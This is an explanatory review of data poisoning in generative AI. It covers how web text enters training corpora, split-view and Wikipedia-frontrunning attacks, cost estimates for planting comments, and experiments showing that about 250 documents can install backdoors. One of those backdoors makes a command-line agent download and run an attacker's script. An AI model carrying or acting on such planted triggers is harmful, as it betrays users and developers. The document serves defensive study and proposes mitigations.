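# Data poisoning of generative AI: the threat model, the evidence, and how the risk is described in public

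## What data poisoning is and what an attacker needs

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Security researchers described the first such attacks in 2006, against software such as detectors of malicious network traffic. The subject has grown since then because generative AI models, which produce text, code or images, learn mostly from material that strangers have put on the web. Anyone who can publish a web page can in principle write a tiny part of the next model's training data. Whether the attack works depends on what happens to the page after it is published.

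### From web page to assistant

Companies that sell AI models rarely disclose how they assemble their data. The Allen Institute for AI discloses this in full, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of its language models from raw data to finished assistant.

Building a corpus, the collection of text on which a model trains, starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). A curation pipeline then extracts the readable text from the pages and removes menus and other boilerplate. Simple rules discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or on a blocklist, and a language filter keeps only the English ones. A classifier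 scores the rest for quality, and deduplication removes copies. After adding academic PDFs and other sources, the Olmo 3 team had about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned text, from which it mixed a corpus of about 6 trillion.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in this corpus. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and question answering, and another on long documents. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers follow with post-training. They first fine-tune the model on example answers, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Next they show it pairs of answers and train it to prefer the better one. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a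 reward for good results.

Outsiders can write to the web stage most easily, by putting up their own sites, editing Wikipedia, or commenting on other people's pages. Post-training data is harder to reach, but outsiders wrote some of it too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 302,406 fine-tuning examples, about one in seven, from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary users and a chatbot. Another 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. An attacker would have had to take part while those collections were open. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training data as usually private and safe, which is too generous as a general rule. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers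 often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose staff an attacker could join. It adds that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning web text.

### What attackers want, and how researchers score them

One aim is to degrade the model. A website owner who resents AI companies might use software called a crawler tarpit to feed their crawlers endless pages of generated nonsense, hoping that any model trained on the pages gets worse.

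Another is to install a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Hu and colleagues built a command-line agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The agent works normally unless the user's request contains a certain kind of file path, in which case it downloads and runs an attacker's script.

The remaining aim is to shift what the model says about a subject. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour Citroën over Renault.

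The aims can overlap. The main backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied degrades a model's output to gibberish, but only after a trigger. The distinction still matters for detection, because a developer who runs ordinary tests will notice a model that has become worse across the board but not one with a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a matching unpoisoned model. A shifted opinion about car makers would show up without a trigger, but no standard benchmark tests for it.

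Papers on data poisoning often report the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned, counted in either documents or tokens. A low rate can still mean a lot of poisoned data. In the 100-billion-token corpus that Hu and colleagues used, a rate of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million documents.

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and each study sets its own scoring rule. Hu and colleagues mostly let the agent try each prompt 32 times and count a success if at least one attempt contains the malicious command. They reason that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This rule produces a higher rate than a single try would. For example, an agent that misbehaves on 5% of independent attempts would score about 81%. Souly and colleagues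 score their gibberish backdoor by how much less predictable the model's text becomes once the trigger appears. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### From spam filters to scraped corpora

The early targets were classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads that learned from its users' mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary English words. After training on them as spam, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and starts to keep legitimate mail out of the inbox. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter was no longer worth using. The study also shows why the unit of the poisoning rate matters. The attack messages were so long that when they made up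 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many tokens as all the genuine mail together.

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls some of the training data, which they called the "contamination assumption". This is realistic for a spam filter, since anyone can send an email, but it was harder to justify in later work on other classifiers. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, extended poisoning to a widely used type of classifier. To study the worst case, they assumed that the attacker knows the victim's training data, an assumption they called generally unrealistic. By 2022, when Cinà, Grosse and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, the field had settled on three categories: indiscriminate attacks that raise the overall error rate, targeted attacks that cause errors on chosen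 inputs, and backdoors. They ended their survey by calling for more realistic assumptions about what attackers know and control.

Backdoors first appeared in 2017, in image recognition. The best-known example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which a model reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when there is a sticker on it. The attacker is a dishonest contractor who trains the model for the victim and can change any part of the process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the model, can't see the training data, and can add only a few images. About 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 made a face recognition system identify anyone wearing a particular accessory as a person the attacker had chosen, with a success rate above 90%. The attacks on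 language models developed directly from this one, although Chen and colleagues mainly had in mind an insider on the team that collected the photographs.

Attackers don't need an insider to poison training data that is scraped from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain that training sets grew from thousands of examples that people had checked to billions that nobody could check. Poisoned examples in these unchecked datasets no longer have to look innocent to a human annotator. Carlini and colleagues also complain that hundreds of papers presumed the attacker could modify the dataset and never asked how. They show two ways to do it, by buying expired web domains that image datasets still pointed to and by editing Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*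 (2026), a survey, still includes "attacker access to the training set" in its definition of poisoning.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Surveys often cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to post racist remarks on Twitter in 2016, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, offer it as proof that poisoning happens outside research. Tay does show that people will try to poison a model, but it picked up its language directly from the users it was talking to. That makes it weak evidence about models whose data is crawled and filtered, and which go through later training.

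### Four things that go by the same name

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers use "poisoning" inconsistently. Outside research, people use the word even more broadly, applying it to at least four related problems.

Prompt injection works on a finished model and doesn't involve its training. The attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. The effect ends when the text is no longer in the model's input. A poisoner may use the same route to deliver a trigger. In one of their tests, Hu and colleagues placed a trigger inside a ticket or log excerpt attached to a harmless task. The trigger contained no instruction, and the model had learned in pretraining how to respond to it.

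People most often confuse data poisoning with the manipulation of retrieval. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system fetches documents that match the question, adds them to the prompt and has the model write its answer from them. A false page can reach the user this way within hours, and removing the page fixes the problem, while a false claim learned in pretraining may persist until the developer trains a new model. The risk is highest in data voids, which are topics with so little reliable material that unreliable sources dominate the search results. Attackers can exploit an assistant's stored memory of past conversations in a similar way. "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with content to influence what language models say, can work through retrieval,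 training or both, and it is seldom possible to tell which from a chatbot's answer alone.

An attacker who controls the training process or the finished model file doesn't need to insert anything into the training data. They can alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and pass the result off as a genuine model. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning. Cinà and colleagues use "data poisoning" for both, which is one reason articles about poisoned web data so often use the stop sign from *BadNets* as an illustration, although Gu and colleagues did not study that threat.

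Model collapse, finally, is a decline in quality that can happen when developers train models on the output of earlier models. It is accidental and produces no particular behaviour.

### Six conditions for a harmful attack

An outsider who has no contacts inside an AI company and can only put text on the web needs six things to go right before they can do harm by data poisoning.

1. The attacker can publish the material somewhere a crawler will look. Site owners decide who may comment or edit, and some of them block crawlers altogether.
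2. The material enters the corpus. It has to come through text extraction, filtering and deduplication, over which the attacker has no control. Some developers publish their filters, though, and an attacker can try a text on those in advance.
3. The model learns from it. A few documents among billions may leave no trace, or they may suffice. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 for their gibberish backdoor.
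4. The behaviour survives post-training. Developers train models at length to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and this may overwrite what the attacker planted without anyone knowing it was there.
5. Something activates the behaviour in use. A rare string of characters makes a precise trigger, but the attacker must then get it in front of the deployed model, which is a second break-in of sorts. Ordinary text that the victim's own work supplies, like the file paths that Hu and colleagues used, spares the attacker this step. A planted opinion needs only a user who asks about the subject.
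6. The result does harm. An agent that issues a malicious command harms nobody if it runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, or if a person has to approve the command first. A false claim harms only those who believe it.

Graf and colleagues put the first two conditions into a formula. The probability that a planted text ends up in the corpus is

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

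Let p be the chance that a page accepts the attacker's text, multiplied by the chance that the text survives crawling and extraction and the chance that it then passes the filters. An attacker who wants n documents in the corpus must try about n/p pages. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 250 documents take about 250,000 attempts. The attacker can therefore make up for low odds at these stages with more attempts, which automation makes practical. Volume helps less with the later conditions. More poisoned pages may teach the model the behaviour more firmly, but they will not get a command past a sandbox.

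The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it, and a single choice by the attacker can change several of them at once. For example, text that looks natural passes filters more easily but may have a less lasting effect on the model. Graf and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the question-and-answer labels from their planted comments. The pretrained models absorbed the bias about as well as before, but almost none of it remained in the two largest models after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues saw the reverse. Ordinary prose that stated the planted rule as a fact worked far better in the finished agent than imitation transcripts of the behaviour, and it is also harder to filter out. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect, including the behaviour they planted, so neither settles whether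 attackers generally face a trade-off between stealth and strength. They do show that multiplying one study's success rate by another's inclusion rate doesn't give a valid estimate of risk.

### Which evidence can answer which question

Pipeline measurement provides evidence on the first two conditions. Researchers insert test text into their own copies of real crawled pages, run published filters over them and count how much of the text survives. This gives measured probabilities, which the field lacked for years, but it does not measure what a model would learn from the surviving text. The figures are also specific to the pipeline tested. Graf and colleagues used a single open pipeline, posted nothing on live websites, and note that the crawlers of large AI companies may behave differently. They may also have overestimated how many pages accept comments from a bot, because the stored copy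 of a page does not always show the site's defences against bots.

Only controlled training experiments, which compare a model trained with the poison to one trained without it, can establish cause. When Hu and colleagues gave their triggered prompts to models pretrained on clean data, those models never produced the malicious command. But the experimenters place the poison in the corpus themselves, so they assume the first two conditions are met. Pretraining is also expensive, so the models are small. The largest had 4 billion parameters in Hu and colleagues' work and 13 billion in Souly and colleagues', far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Many experiments also leave the later conditions untested. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because they did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues did,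 and reached the fifth condition, but they used prompts generated for the purpose and there was no real victim.

Field studies examine tools and campaigns in actual use, such as how many artists run software that alters their images to interfere with AI training, or what crawlers do on a site that serves them junk. These studies can show that people attempt poisoning, what it takes, and how the targets respond. They can't measure the effect on any commercial model, because the researchers have no unpoisoned copy to compare it with.

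An audit of a deployed system puts questions to a chatbot and scores the answers. It is the closest of the four to what users experience, but the worst at explaining it. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training or just found it on the web, and Sadeddine and colleagues point out that developers do not usually share full details of their training data. An auditor who can switch off web search can partly distinguish between these explanations. Audits are nearly useless for detecting backdoors, because the model will behave normally on every question that does not contain the trigger.

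## Getting planted text into a training corpus

Researchers who insert poison into a corpus themselves tend to cite Carlini and colleagues, as Souly and colleagues do, for the claim that an outsider could have put it there. Hu and colleagues write that earlier work has shown that getting poison into a web-scale crawl is practical. But Carlini and colleagues measured attacks on image datasets and Wikipedia, which don't show how a document gets through Common Crawl and the filters behind most text corpora. There was no estimate for ordinary web pages until Graf and colleagues published one in July 2026.

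### Buying dead addresses in an image dataset

For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, publishers of image datasets such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, release a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images. People who want to train on the dataset download the images themselves, possibly years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and serve a different image from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different content at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses to the list.

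In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets. About 0.7% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.5% of those in COYO-700M, a similar collection, were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of either dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released while they were working on their paper, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it that day, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year the publisher spent collecting the image addresses.

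They then tested on their own copy of LAION-400M whether so few images could affect a model. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they chose an unrelated picture and substituted it for 1,000 images whose captions contained the label. A model trained on the altered dataset to match pictures with text gave the wrong label to six of the ten pictures. In a second attack on the same model, they made a safety filter flag nine of ten harmless pictures as sexually explicit. Each targeted picture required changing 0.00025% of the dataset.

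The attack only affects people who download the dataset after the domains change owners. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. Over six months they identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for domains with both a new owner and new pictures, a possible sign that someone had already carried out the attack. They found one, in the CC3M dataset, and its owner was serving advertisements.

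An old remedy is for the publisher to add a cryptographic hash of each image to the list. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, so the downloader can discard every image that doesn't match. Six datasets now provide these hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional check to the download tool that accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged. COYO-700M has only a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image and which an attacker can fool.

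A strict hash check has a different drawback, because it rejects any image that has changed, even harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably just been resized or converted to another format. This is why LAION-400M's publishers made the hashes optional. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first posted their results.

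### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in a training corpus. However, Wikipedia bars crawlers from its live site and publishes periodic snapshots for them instead. The snapshot process goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it a few minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

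The researchers estimate, without having edited any articles, that 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia could have been poisoned. They combined their errors in predicting snapshot times with 18 months of records on how quickly editors revert changes. An edit fails if it comes after the snapshot, or so early that someone reverts it first, and the estimate assumes the timing that best balances these two risks.

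The 6.5% figure is easy to misread. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, says that 6.5% of English Wikipedia is modifiable. The figure is a share of articles, not of text, and it assumes that the attacker tries to edit every article once. That would require millions of edits in the day or so that a snapshot takes, and Carlini and colleagues concede that rate limits and bans would probably prevent it. The figure makes more sense as the success rate of a single well-timed edit. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned articles needs about 3,850 edits. The attacker may need fewer, since the estimate assumes the worst about timing errors and allows no second attempt on an article.

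Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed because their snapshots take less time and run more predictably. Carlini and colleagues examined 35 languages other than English and found that 22 were easier to poison than English. The median share that could be poisoned was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

The paper proposes two fixes. Wikipedia could snapshot its articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them if editors take two and a half hours on average to catch vandalism. Or it could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out, but the paper doesn't mention any change to the snapshots.

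A poisoned Wikipedia article then faces little filtering. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues stripped the markup from Wikipedia and removed articles of 25 words or fewer, but they describe no quality filter like the one they used on web pages. However, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply only 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's final corpus, compared with 76% from Common Crawl. The Wikipedia text also dates from March 2023, so editing an article today cannot affect that corpus.

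### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied an attack on the much larger web portion, in which a bot leaves comments under other people's articles and blog posts. The attacker does not know which pages a crawler will visit. They estimated the three probabilities in their formula one after another, using stored pages from the December 2025 crawl. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) gives the size of that crawl as 2.16 billion pages.

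The researchers scanned 181,857 of the pages for comment sections and found them on 3.4%. On these pages, they replaced existing comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the text extraction tool that the Olmo 3 team used, and 71.9% of the planted comments appeared in the extracted text.

The filters did most of the damage. Rules on length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. The English filter passed 40.4% of what was left, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, for a combined rate of 5.5%. The whole estimate is therefore

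P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

These factors multiply to 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To plant the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, the attacker must try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013).

A bot has to post about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). Graf and colleagues describe the task as poisoning between 100,000 and a million web pages, which makes it sound harder than it is. The 190,000 pages are a random selection from the crawl, and a bot can skip the 96.6% of them that have no comments.

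An attacker who comments only on English pages could need fewer comments. The English filter removes more than half of the pages that reach it, and this attacker avoids nearly all of that loss. Removing the factor of 0.404 from the calculation lowers the number to about 2,600 comments. This assumes that English pages do no worse at the other stages, which seems safe.

The wording of the comment matters much less than the choice of page. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments, a difference they don't consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but the comments didn't survive noticeably more often. This is probably because the filters score each page as a whole, and a comment of a few dozen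 words barely changes the score of a long article, so a spammer's comment is more likely to survive on a high-quality page.

The paper also compares its 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents available for Olmo 3. In theory, then, comments could reach more documents than Wikipedia contributes. But 0.13% is an upper limit, and reaching it would take a comment on every page that has a comment section, about 73 million pages in the December crawl alone.

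### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements and found that they don't work as a way to get planted text into a training corpus, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on thousands of sites whose owners never see it beforehand.

Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running its scripts. Advertising networks choose which advertisement to show only once those scripts run, so the saved pages usually lack the advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders. Most of the rest could not be classified, a few were image banners, and there were no text advertisements.

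Some crawlers do run scripts, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% held a sealed frame whose content the browser hides from the surrounding page and from a crawler that reads that page. Another 5.6% contained readable text. The researchers checked this text by hand and found that none of it came from an advertiser. About two thirds was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray code.

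In the formula, P(captured | injectable) is practically zero. The result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner approves. A crawler may well read these as normal text, but buying them by the thousand would be slow and conspicuous.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, so the poison must also survive the rewriting. Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on the four kinds of poison used in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They planted each kind in at least 250 pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

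| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the preceding text | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful question with a trigger, and a compliant answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a text but changes its exact wording, so it destroys poison that depends on a rare string. In the third row, the harmful answer survived in 70% of pages. The backdoor is mostly gone, but the model would still train on the harmful answers, so paraphrasing may not be an improvement.

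Rewriting therefore partly defends against backdoors with unusual triggers but defends poorly against planted opinions. It might also do little against Hu and colleagues' plain-prose poison with file-path triggers. But Graf and colleagues didn't test poison of that kind, and a paraphrase could still garble the command it is meant to teach.

### How far the estimate carries

The figure of 190,000 pages depends on a particular set of filters, on simulated comments and on a threshold from a different experiment.

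The simulated filters at least let through a similar share of pages to the real ones. In Graf and colleagues' test, 11.6% of comment pages passed both the basic rules and the English filter. When the Olmo 3 team applied these steps to 252.6 billion documents, 15.4% remained.

Other developers filter differently. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran 1,904 unfiltered responses from Common Crawl through reconstructions of three other open pipelines, those behind the corpora C4, FineWeb and DCLM. The share that survived was 15.3% for C4, 8.7% for FineWeb and 0.2% for DCLM. If a planted comment is no more or less likely to pass than an ordinary page, and Graf and colleagues' other two probabilities stay the same, then the cost of 250 included comments varies a great deal:

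| Pipeline | Pages that pass the filters | Pages to search | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.3% | 67,000 | 2,300 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 120,000 | 4,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.5% | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 5.1 million | 170,000 |

These numbers are rough, especially the last row, which is based on about four surviving pages. Each pipeline also uses its own extraction tool, which may treat comments differently. Still, a strict quality filter can evidently make this attack dozens of times more expensive, even if the filter wasn't designed to stop it.

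Commercial pipelines may differ by more than this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus built from 245 billion raw pages, some from outside suppliers and some from a selected portion of Common Crawl. Its developers split the pages into general English, science, code and mathematics and filtered each group by its own rules. A comment on a cookery blog would have a different chance of passing those filters than one on a programming forum, and an outsider could not calculate either chance.

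The simulation also left out everything that happens on a live website. Graf and colleagues did get automated comments through without an account on WordPress sites they set up with default settings. But of the 372,883 pages with comment software they counted, only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments without an account. An attacker who uses only those pages has to search about 820,000 pages instead of 190,000 to post the same number of comments.

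The effect of spam filters and moderators is harder to estimate. If they removed nine comments in ten, the attacker would need to post 63,000. They could also remove a larger share, since thousands of similar comments don't succeed or fail independently. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, and a widely used spam filter that recognised the pattern could block most of the campaign at once.

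A crawler collects a planted comment only if it visits the page after the attacker posts. Graf and colleagues in effect assumed that it would, because they put their comments into pages that Common Crawl had already saved. But Common Crawl's selection of pages changes quite a bit over time. Of the 2.16 billion addresses in its December crawl, it had never visited 783 million before. This matters less when developers combine many crawls, as the Olmo 3 team did with 104, because a comment that stays up for years has many chances to be collected.

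Combining crawls also makes deduplication more important than it was in the simulation, where it had no effect. Deduplication cut Olmo 3's web data from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. When a page had several near-copies, the team kept the most recent one. A version with a planted comment would therefore tend to replace the clean older versions if the comment was still there at the latest crawl. If a moderator had deleted the comment by then, the team would keep the clean version.

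The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that 250 comments would be enough. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of random gibberish after a trigger, whereas Graf and colleagues' comments are about 50 tokens of fluent prose surrounded by someone else's article. No experiment has shown that 250 such comments would install a backdoor. Rewriting removes the kind of gibberish that did install one, and how likely that gibberish is to pass ordinary filters is also unknown, because the 5.5% figure is for fluent questions and answers.

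Matching Souly and colleagues' 420,000 poisoned tokens would take about 8,400 comments in the corpus, or about 210,000 posted at Olmo 3's rate of survival. These figures are rough, because the number of separate documents may matter more than their length. Planting opinions could take even more comments. The lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' own training experiments was 0.001% of tokens, which in a corpus as large as Olmo 3's would be more than a million comments, or about 30 million posted. An attack would take far less effort if it needs only a fixed number of documents than if it needs a fixed share of the corpus.

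English is also the hardest language to saturate, and Graf and colleagues expect languages with little text online to be easier. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, which is some evidence that a single kind of publisher can supply a large share of the text in such a language. State media publish these articles openly, unlike covert comments, but someone planting text in a small corpus would have far less other text to compete with.

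Planted text can still plausibly enter a corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found a page of nonsense generated by a protest tool in the released version of FineWeb. But 190,000 is an estimate of how many pages are needed to get 250 short comments past one set of filters, not yet of how many are needed to create a backdoor.

### What developers and websites could change

Existing quality filters don't test for poison, and checking whether a page is fluent and well formatted won't catch false text that is both. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran poisoned texts from three published attacks, and clean versions of the same texts, through the pipelines. The survival rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests more of the poisoned texts survived.

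Graf and colleagues suggest that developers should instead consider where a piece of text came from. The extraction tool could recognise comment sections and either drop them or filter them separately from the article. This would address the attack directly, since a planted comment would no longer benefit from the quality of its host page. Dropping all comments would lose much genuine discussion, including answers to technical questions that developers probably want. Filtering them separately would keep the good ones but bring back the problem of telling a planted opinion from a sincere one.

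They also propose giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, and comparing copies of the same page from different crawls to flag new comments. The comparison needs an earlier copy, and 36% of the addresses in the December crawl were new to Common Crawl. It would also flag every new honest comment, so it works better for choosing pages to inspect than for filtering.

Website owners can lower the first probability in the formula by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and using moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. They already have a reason to do this, because readers dislike spam. Because so many sites use WordPress, a change to its default settings could affect a large part of the web. Graf and colleagues didn't test these measures, so it isn't known how much each would reduce the 0.13% or how quickly attackers would adapt.

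## How many poisoned documents a model needs to see

The figure of 250 documents comes from one set of experiments, which Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training corpus.

### The percentage assumption

Earlier work measured the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, reported that three of its four attacks lasted through post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The simplest attack, a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, lasted with only 0.001% poisoned.

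Larger models seemed safer on this assumption because developers train them on more data. Under a common guideline, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the most efficient amount of training data is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to plant 260 million tokens, and that number would grow with each new generation of models.

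The earlier experiments could not show whether the share of poisoned documents or their number matters. Every model in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, whatever its size, trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so doubling the share also doubled the number. The lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, amounted to 1 million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used.

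### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the amount of data that the Chinchilla guideline recommends. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, to vary the amount of data while keeping the model size fixed. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and data size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated each run with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

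The researchers planted the gibberish backdoor, using documents that start like ordinary ones and turn into random tokens after the trigger. This backdoor is not very useful to an attacker, but researchers can measure its effect at any point in pretraining. They can't do the same for a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger.

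The measure is perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. That threshold is a judgement about when text becomes noticeably worse, but little depends on it, since the successful models finished with increases above 200.

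### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size, and with 500 it worked sooner.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published training curves that show when each model acquired the backdoor. With 500 poisoned documents, all four sizes began to produce gibberish after the trigger about 20% to 25% of the way through training, when they had seen 100 to 125 of the documents. With 250, the timing varied more, from about 45% of the way through training for the 2-billion-parameter model to about 75% for the 600-million-parameter model. The latter, the smallest of the four, also ended with the weakest backdoor, an increase of about 240 compared with at least 400 for the others. If the percentage of poisoned data determined the effect, the smallest model would have changed first and ended with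 the strongest backdoor, because the same 250 documents were a 22 times larger share of its data than of the largest model's.

For a given model, the amount of clean data made little difference. The 600-million-parameter model changed after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The two largest models changed after about 100 to 125. So although 250 is the lowest number that Souly and colleagues tried successfully, the true minimum for this attack could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

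At 1,680 tokens per document, the table compares the share that 250 documents make up with the number an attacker would need for 0.1%.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
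| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, the attack needed about 620 times fewer documents than the 0.1% assumption implies. That comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the 0.1% figure came from attacks that were harder than making a model produce gibberish and had to survive post-training. The earlier rate for gibberish alone, 0.001%, implies about 1,550 documents for the 13-billion-parameter model, six times as many as the attack needed. The gap would widen with larger corpora if the number of documents needed really is fixed.

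### Documents or training steps

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a bit closer to what a real attacker might want than gibberish, because it changes the model's output in a controlled way instead of breaking it. To save money, they resumed training from the halfway point of an existing model instead of starting from scratch, and mixed poison into the training data. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers have published copies saved at many points during pretraining.

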